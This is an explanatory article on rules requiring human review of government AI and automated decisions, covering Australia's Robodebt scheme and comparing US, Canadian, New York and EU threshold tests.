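# Human-authorization requirements in government AI procurement and use

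## What a human-authorization requirement is

A human-authorization requirement is a rule that a person must judge or approve an AI system's output, or be able to stop it, before or while a public body acts on it. Governments apply such rules to welfare payments, policing, immigration files, office paperwork and weapons. Some rules require an official to read every case, while others require only one signature before anyone switches the system on.

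Suppose a benefits agency pays a monthly allowance to people on low incomes. Its software compares what recipients declared with their wage records, finds a mismatch for one woman, and recommends stopping her payment. The letter is ready to print. Human-authorization requirements differ in who has to do what before it is sent.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which officials usually cite as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to presume that AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit. High-impact AI must have human oversight "suitable" for its use. Agencies have wide discretion over what counts as suitable and can interpret the word in at least four ways.

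### Where the person stands

The strictest arrangement puts a *human in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until a person approves it. For example, a caseworker reviews a mismatch in a woman's file and decides whether to send her a letter. This arrangement covers more than one way of working. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in US public benefits, separates reviewers who receive a finished recommendation and keep or change it from those who use the output as a tool in reaching their own decision. It also describes a setup in which staff feed information to the software and the software makes the final determination, so nobody authorizes the result.

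With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The software would stop payments and post the letters, and a supervisor would track the totals. She could halt the run if the number of stopped payments jumped from 300 a week to 4,000, but she would probably never notice one wrong letter.

Military writers use the same two phrases. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop" because the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same drone can operate under either arrangement, so a requirement has to cover operating procedures as well as design.

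A third possibility is *review on appeal*. The letter goes out and the payments stop, and a person reviews the file only if the woman objects. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This saves work because caseworkers read only the contested files. But the woman may not know that software played any part, and if she misreads the letter or misses the deadline, no person reviews her file.

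Finally, an official can approve the system once, before it goes into use, and leave the individual decisions to it. M-25-21 requires this kind of approval for high-impact tools. An independent reviewer inside the agency looks for gaps in the impact assessment, and then somebody must sign to accept the risk before the agency deploys the tool. An earlier weapons policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, required three senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An official who signs at this stage knows nothing about the woman in the example but, unlike a caseworker, can refuse the tool altogether.

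Specialists disagree about when human judgment matters most. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use it if it doesn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that supervision of the running system is potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Both seem right about different failures. Unsuitable tools need to be ruled out early because one that is wrong half the time would make more errors than any team of caseworkers could catch, and supervision is still needed because even a good tool gets some cases wrong. M-25-21 combines the approaches, with a signature at the start, oversight during use and an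 appeal afterwards.

### When review is meaningful

If a caseworker has to clear 200 proposals to stop benefits by five o'clock and clicks "approve" on all of them, a person has authorized every letter, but the agency has gained almost nothing from requiring her approval.

Review is usually called *meaningful* when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the operator a means to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override a decision, and intentions that fit the role. For the caseworker, that means a "reject" button that works, the wage records on her screen instead of just a risk score, a manager who won't punish her for using the button, and a goal of getting the case right instead of hitting a quota.

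A requirement can fail when any one of these is missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

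The EDPS also says a welfare system should be designed to recognize cases it can't handle and pass them to a person. One of its examples is a conflict between income records and declared income, as in the woman's case. It warns that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one.

Time is scarcest in war. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike recommended by an allied country's AI model. The legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. There is a human in the loop, but whether ninety seconds allows for judgment depends on what the commander already knew and whether anyone has written down what to check. The article criticizes published Australian doctrine for not specifying what to check.

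### Why require a person, and why not

Officials most often justify the requirement as a way to correct errors. A caseworker may know, or find out with one phone call, that the "undeclared wages" were back pay from last year, context the software lacked. Another reason is legal. Benefits laws generally give an official or agency the power to stop a payment, and software holds no office, so someone with that power should exercise it.

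Accountability is a separate reason, since a named decision-maker gives an auditor, a court or a legislature someone to question. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), though written to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting civil-liberties obligations. The appeal to dignity is harder to define. People feel that a decision that could leave them without money for food should come from another human being. The Office of Management and Budget comes close to this idea when it treats uses where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible as a source of AI risk.

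However, human approval is slow and expensive. M-25-21 gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. Agencies also often buy these tools to get through very large caseloads, and every human check reduces the savings.

Adding a person can also make decisions worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns that a hybrid system can combine the worst of both, with human slowness delaying the machine and human bias making its decisions less consistent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, creates the opposite risk that the person corrects nothing.

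The most serious objection to these requirements is that they give false reassurance. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, noted that human oversight had become central to efforts worldwide to regulate government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that failures in these setups are often outside the human's control, so the law should avoid scapegoating the human. If that's right, accountability is a good reason for a human reviewer only where the review is meaningful. When a caseworker has 200 files to review, holding them responsible for a wrong letter mostly protects whoever set the quota.

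### What kind of rule it is

If the agency posts the letter without going through the caseworker, the woman's options depend heavily on the kind of document that contains the requirement.

A *statute* is the most durable form. Only the legislature can amend it, and courts apply it. Outsiders can often enforce it, but some statutes impose duties on agencies without giving individuals a right to sue. The European Union's main rules on automated decisions have similar strength because they are regulations that bind directly in every member state. US federal statutes are less detailed. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required the budget office to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but much of the detail, including the current rules on human oversight, comes from the budget office.

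Some members of Congress want more in statute. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For the text to become law, both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it, or Congress has to override a veto.

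An *executive memorandum* binds the agencies it addresses, and its issuer can replace it at any time. NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI in one sentence, and M-25-21 rescinded its own predecessor, M-24-10, after about a year. Neither gives the public grounds to sue. NSPM-11 includes the standard clause that it creates no enforceable right against the United States, and a footnote to M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Enforcement happens inside government. The budget office can ask an agency to show compliance, and the agency must stop using a high-impact tool that fails the minimum practices. If nobody in government enforces the requirement, the woman cannot use the memorandum to enforce it herself.

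A *departmental directive* works one level down. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military through its chain of command. The Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the original, and whoever held that office could waive most of the special weapons review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. The department can rewrite its own directive, as it did in January 2023, when it left the core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The president can also order a rewrite, as happened in NSPM-11. Outsiders generally have no more power to enforce a directive than a memorandum.

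*Guidance* is advice. Its issuer can revise it at any time, and ignoring it does not by itself break the law. The EDPS paper is an example, and its introduction states that it does not interpret the law. Guidance can still matter indirectly, when a regulator or judge considers what a careful agency would have done.

A *contract clause* binds the agency and its vendor. They can usually change it by agreement, and either can sue over a breach. The woman normally can't sue because she is not a party to the contract. A clause could require a vendor to build in an approval step or keep a log of overrides. Clauses can also serve a different kind of control. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

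In the United States, that leaves the woman to rely mostly on law that isn't about AI, such as the appeal rights in the benefit programme itself. Such law can be effective. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that litigation over Michigan's faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud has produced $75 million of state liability.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

The dates for NATO and for British and Australian defence follow The Cove.

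- **November 2012:** US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09
- **May 2018:** the EU's General Data Protection Regulation begins to apply
- **April 2019:** Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making takes effect
- **December 2020:** US AI in Government Act
- **October 2021:** NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence (revised July 2024)
- **January 2023:** Directive 3000.09 reissued
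- **March 2024:** US budget office memorandum M-24-10
- **August 2024:** the EU AI Act enters into force
- **October 2024:** US National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25)
- **November 2024:** British Joint Service Publication 936
- **April 2025:** M-25-21 replaces M-24-10; M-25-22, on procurement, accompanies it
- **June 2025:** Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act
- **March 2026:** Australia's Defence AI policy
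- **June 2026:** NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25
- **September 2026:** NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for an updated Directive 3000.09 passes, with no public confirmation that the department met it

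## How Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human review from welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under an unlawful scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government sent hundreds of thousands of people letters much like the one in the benefits-agency example. It compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Where the two differed, it demanded an explanation and often then payment. For most of that time, software did nearly all of this work.

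Robodebt used no machine learning, only data matching, fixed rules and division. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that it was not technically an AI system. But it is probably the best-documented case of a government taking officials out of individual decisions, because a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report, which describes the process before and after that change.

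### From investigating to averaging

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had matched its records against tax data for years. A mismatch only marked a file for possible review, and each year compliance officers took on about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was an easy explanation. If not, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department raised debts only after these steps.

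Officers needed the detail because the Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Employers gave the tax office a total and a period of employment, and could give the period as the whole financial year. The total can suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which fortnights the person earned the money in.

The online version, which the department launched in full in September 2016, worked like this:

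1. Software compared the employer's total with the recipient's declarations. If they differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
2. If the recipient supplied other evidence and the department accepted it, the calculation used that evidence.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period. This is *income averaging*.
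4. Wherever the averaged income was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software treated the difference in benefit as an overpayment. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits, through repayment plans and debt collectors, or out of tax refunds.

People could harm their own case by confirming correct information. They logged on, saw the right employer and annual total, and confirmed them without being warned that the software would then average the figure. The department had also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters asked about income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

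### A debt where none exists

For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose his job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. He would correctly declare zero income each fortnight he was on benefits. His employer would report A$26,000 for the financial year.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
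| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If the recipient's income averages A$1,000 a fortnight, the scheme calculates that he was overpaid A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,435. He actually owes nothing, because the annual income is correct but averaging assigns some of it to fortnights when he didn't earn it.

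An officer following the old procedure would have caught the error before step 3, after the mismatch appeared but before it became a debt. His benefit claim might already have recorded when the job ended. If it didn't, a phone call could have settled the question, and failing that, the employer's pay records would have shown no wages after the thirteenth fortnight. Under Robodebt he had to make that check himself, which he could do only if the letter reached him and he understood it.

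The result also depended on whether the employer had reported the exact dates of the job. If it had, averaging would have put A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and produced no debt. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explained on the site Austaxpolicy that averaging suited people with steady earnings all year. He said it was likely to be wrong for many others, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

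### Volume and harm

The department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly a fiftyfold increase. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken more than four decades at the old pace. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Commission's overview describes removing staff as critical to those savings.

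The 2015 pilots had already shown what would happen, as only about 40 per cent of the people in them made contact. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission found that a pilot pointed to probably inaccurate debts in 60 per cent of the planned reviews. The department's own count after the launch showed that, by 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

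Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court gave the most recent totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement. He put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of that from some 381,000 of them. The Commission's 2023 figures were slightly lower, at A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

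Some of these people did owe money. When the department recalculated their debts lawfully, a few groups owed at least as much as it had collected. But the department could not have known this from their average income.

Some recipients first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Others paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't face the process or couldn't find the records to disprove the claim. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and Beach wrote of "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the scheme. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing a relative or someone else close to them in this way.

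### The legal advice that nobody acted on

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the Act called for actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed to have both the plan and the legal changes developed.

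By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had reversed, a finding he rejected. As prime minister he apologised for the scheme in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

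The next good chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, after weeks of press reports about wrong debts. The Department of Social Services obtained a new in-house opinion, which cited no statute or case, that officials could rely on averaging "as a last resort". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was then examining the scheme, and the Commission found that both departments set out to deceive his office. His April 2017 report said the system raised accurate debts on the information available, but it did not address whether averaging was legal. Ministers later cited the report as proof that averaging was legal.

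Meanwhile, some recipients were winning appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions. Its members repeatedly held that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, reached the same conclusion in a draft advice, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

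### From *Amato* to the 2025 settlement

Two recipients finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt to nil, hoping to end the case, which would also avoid a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion, and in September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period.

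The government then settled the second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. Recipients began a class action the same day.

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on unjust enrichment, one of the main claims in the class action, and the government promised to refund or cancel the debts based on averaged income. The class action settled for a further A$112 million, and a judge approved the settlement in June 2021.

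The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the earlier settlement so that they could argue *misfeasance in public office*. Here that meant officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had been recklessly indifferent to the harm it would do. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the period from 2017, but no court has decided it because the parties settled.

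Most people who registered can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their circumstances, and an individual assessment that could pay more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, as of 21 October 2026, fixed payments were expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments were expected to start in mid-2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that funded the litigation has gone to the appeals court over its payout. SBS put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the original package was meant to save.

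### Would a human reviewer have prevented it?

Sun summarized the Commission's message as "there should have been a human in the loop", and the report supports this well. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the report's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. The old investigations would have caught the error in the worked example.

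However, Services Australia lists a manual process as the first version of Robodebt. In 2015 staff handled cases by hand, and when a recipient did not respond, they relied on the same tax data to raise a debt. An officer who divides A$26,000 by 26 gets A$1,000, just as the software does, and has no more right to demand repayment. The declaration in *Amato* was about what averaged income can prove, which is the same whether a person or a computer calculates the average.

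Having staff around the online system did not help much either. In January 2017 a Centrelink whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided. The department introduced a manual check, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The software had followed its rules in the man's case, so an officer told to confirm that it had would have approved his debt.

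Robodebt was also subject to two other forms of human oversight. Cabinet approved the scheme before it started, based on a description that left out the income averaging. Tribunal members reviewed individual debts on appeal and applied the law correctly, but the department declined to apply their reasoning more widely. The removal of caseworkers explains much of the scheme's scale, because officers could not have investigated 20,000 files a week, but it doesn't explain why the debts were unlawful. Requiring a person to approve every debt would have helped only if that person also had to find evidence of what the recipient earned in each fortnight and was free to drop the case without it.

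### Australia's unfinished law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Its recommendations on automation do not call for a person to approve each decision.

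In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted in the report, some only in principle. It promised to consider these two, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, which iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described as one of five AI safety priorities.

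As of late 2026, Australia still has no general statute. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgments, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX, a parliamentary tracker, records no progress since then. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), and a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing.

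A narrower disclosure rule starts on 10 December 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects, even where a person makes the final decision. This disclosure could tell people that a system exists, but a Robodebt recipient would have needed to know how the system had calculated the debt.

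In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms made or planned since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The pressure to find A$1.7 billion in savings seems to be one such cause that a right of appeal does not address.

For now, authority to automate decisions has to come from the Acts that govern each programme. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials on drafting legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under an Act. Senate committees then examine whether a bill would automate decisions that call for judgment. The safeguards can therefore differ between programmes. In June 2026, Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on the National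 Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, because it would enable automated decisions with "so few safeguards". They wanted the bill to specify which decisions were safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed in August.

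## Which government uses of AI trigger the requirement

Several of the rules that governments now apply to AI would not cover Robodebt. The US memorandum M-25-21 doesn't count software that only follows fixed rules as AI, though Canada's directive on automated decisions would probably cover Robodebt. Whether anyone has to check an output depends on a threshold test, and governments differ on what to test, who applies it and what duties follow.

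### The US test: a principal basis for a significant decision

The Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
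- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

An agency has to judge how much the decision matters and how much the AI's output contributes to it. The memorandum gives ample guidance on the decision's importance but almost none on the output's contribution, and it never defines "principal basis". A footnote adds only that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

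To make classification easier, M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, hiring and firing of federal staff, and some kinds of translation. One category covers government benefits, from applications to penalties, and explicitly includes fraud detection. But the presumption applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so an agency must first decide whether its system does, which is harder than matching a use to a category.

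An official who thinks a listed use is not really high-impact can rebut the presumption:

1. The official documents in writing why the tool doesn't meet the definition, and notifies the agency's chief AI officer.
2. The chief AI officer can reopen the question at any time and classify the tool as high-impact.
3. The agency publishes a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as the law allows.
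4. The budget office sees the determination itself if it asks.

M-25-21 requires the agency to apply the minimum practices, including human oversight, only if the tool stays high-impact. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

The previous memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, had two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that significantly affected their rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to apply a common set of safeguards to both categories and extra ones to rights-impacting AI, such as telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 merged the categories, dropped the environment from the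 definition and applied one set of practices to all the AI it covered. It also let "an appropriate agency official" rebut the presumption, which M-24-10 had left to the chief AI officer. M-25-21 kept the phrase "principal basis", and its meaning is still uncertain.

### Canada's test: any help with a decision, then a score

Canada determines separately whether its rules cover a system and whether a person must make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Administrative decisions are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's June 2025 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary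 and the officer makes the final decision.

Under Canada's directive, the type of technology matters much less than in the United States. Software that follows fixed rules is covered if it replaces or assists human judgment, but software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, is not. Data matching for an officer is also covered, so Robodebt would probably have been too. The bigger gaps are in which agencies and older systems the directive covers. It doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit, and it covers systems from before April 2020 only if the department has significantly modified them.

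A department with a covered system then fills in a questionnaire. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. They cover the algorithm, the data, the people affected, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. Earning at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points lowers a department's risk score by 15 per cent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level.

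| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A person |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. At Levels III and IV, that text also requires people to intervene at specific points before the final decision, and requires the head of the department (Level III) or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers (Level IV), to approve the system before it goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) later proposed keeping the human decision at the top two levels and added that staff should be able to override the software at the lower two. The directive has changed since 2023, but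 the 2026 guidance confirms that human involvement still increases with the level.

Near the boundary between Levels II and III, the discount for safeguards can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, even though the decision is just as hard to reverse as before. A system that scores 95 out of 169 risk points, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. With good enough safeguards, its score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent, and it drops to Level II. This is defensible if the safeguards reduce the risk, but an audit trail mostly helps people find errors after they happen.

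### New York's test, enacted twice and repealed twice

New York State tried a simpler and broader trigger. Its LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government), which the governor signed in December 2024, would have barred state agencies from using an automated decision-making system without "continued and operational meaningful human review" if the system helped to deliver public assistance, materially affected someone's rights, safety or welfare, or affected a right under a statute or constitution. It would also have barred agencies from buying such a system without human review. The definition of this review required reviewers to understand the system's limits, be trained in its use and have the authority to change the outcome, but it did not mention giving them enough time.

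The duty never took effect. In February 2025 a bill from the New York State Assembly deleted it, along with the definition of meaningful review. A second act, passed by the New York State Senate (2025) and the Assembly that June and signed in December, restored the definition and extended it to local government. It required impact assessments signed by someone responsible for the human review. The wording seems to assume that such review would exist, but no clause plainly requires it. That part also had a delayed start, and a bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the repeal on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026).

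The surviving law requires state agencies to publish lists of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and requires the state to keep a public inventory of AI systems that materially affect people's safety, welfare or rights. It also protects public employees by barring agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical account by a free-market think tank, argues that this bars AI from almost any task civil servants now perform. It found no formal disputes that tested this reading. The employee protections expire in July 2028.

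If caseworkers currently decide who qualifies for a benefit, handing that decision to a model could violate the act's job protections. Those protections might keep a caseworker in the job, but the act does not require the caseworker to look for the model's mistakes.

### The EU test: a list with exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the system's intended purpose. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

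- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Under the EU AI Act, a system has to match one of the specific uses listed within an area. For benefits, these uses are evaluating people's eligibility for essential public assistance, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it. A system that matches is normally classed as "high-risk", and high-risk systems require human oversight. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

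Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions. It can perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications. It can improve work a person has already finished, such as by polishing the wording of a letter. It can detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Or it can do a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating the documents in a file.

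None of these exemptions applies if the system *profiles* people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, for instance by predicting their behaviour or reliability.

The *provider* makes the first decision. This is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is often a vendor, but an agency that builds its own tool is also a provider. A provider claiming an exemption must document its reasons and, under the Act as adopted, register the system in an EU database. National regulators can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

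### One fraud model under four tests

Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on past fraud cases. Every month the model scores 50,000 recipients, and investigators open files on the 500 with the highest scores. An investigator collects evidence for each file and decides whether to propose stopping payments.

In the United States, whether a fraud-detection score triggers the requirement depends on which decision counts. The score is clearly a principal basis for opening a file. But an official could argue that the decision with a significant effect is the one to stop payments, and that it rests on evidence the investigator collected. Counting the opening of the file seems the better reading, because M-25-21 covers actions as well as decisions and lists fraud detection separately from penalties. Listing it would add little if only the penalty mattered. Still, the other reading is plausible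 enough for an official to put in writing. The question arises only for federal agencies, and states run many of the largest benefit programmes, including food assistance and Medicaid.

Canada's rules are clearer about which uses they cover. The Government of Canada counts the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, even if another decision follows. The guide also specifically includes scoring a client and estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction. The uncertainty is in the questionnaire score. If the model scored 56 per cent, a person would have to decide whether to open each file. If strong safeguards lowered the score to 48 per cent, the software could open all 500 files by itself.

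New York's 2024 text would have required meaningful review when an agency uses a model to choose whom to investigate, because that choice affects people's welfare and rights. Under the current law, the model probably belongs in the state inventory, but nobody has to review its output. If staff used to make that choice, their union could object that the agency has transferred one of their duties to the model.

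In the EU, a vendor could argue that ranking people for investigation falls outside Annex III because it comes before any evaluation of eligibility. That argument is weak if the agency bought the tool to revoke or reclaim benefits. The vendor could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because a model that predicts which people are committing fraud is profiling them.

Two design changes affect these answers very differently. In the first, the agency calls the score advisory, and investigators see it next to tips from the public and earlier case notes, then choose the files themselves. In the second, staff replace the model with a few fixed rules, such as flagging anyone whose declared income is more than $1,000 below the figure in their tax records.

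| Version of the tool | US federal agency | Canada | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking selects the files | Probably high-impact | Covered; a person decides at Levels III and IV | Inventory only | Probably high-risk |
| The score is advisory | An official can argue it is not high-impact | Still covered | Probably inventory only | Probably still high-risk |
| Staff write fixed rules | Not AI | Probably still covered | Probably not in the inventory | Probably not AI |

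Calling the score advisory makes the most difference in the United States. Sometimes it should, because investigators now weigh several kinds of evidence instead of relying on the ranking. But the agency could rename the score without changing anything else. If investigators still open 480 of the 500 highest-scoring files, the score is a principal basis for their choices, even if the manual describes it as advisory. M-25-21 does not require the agency to count how many of those files investigators open before an official rebuts the presumption.

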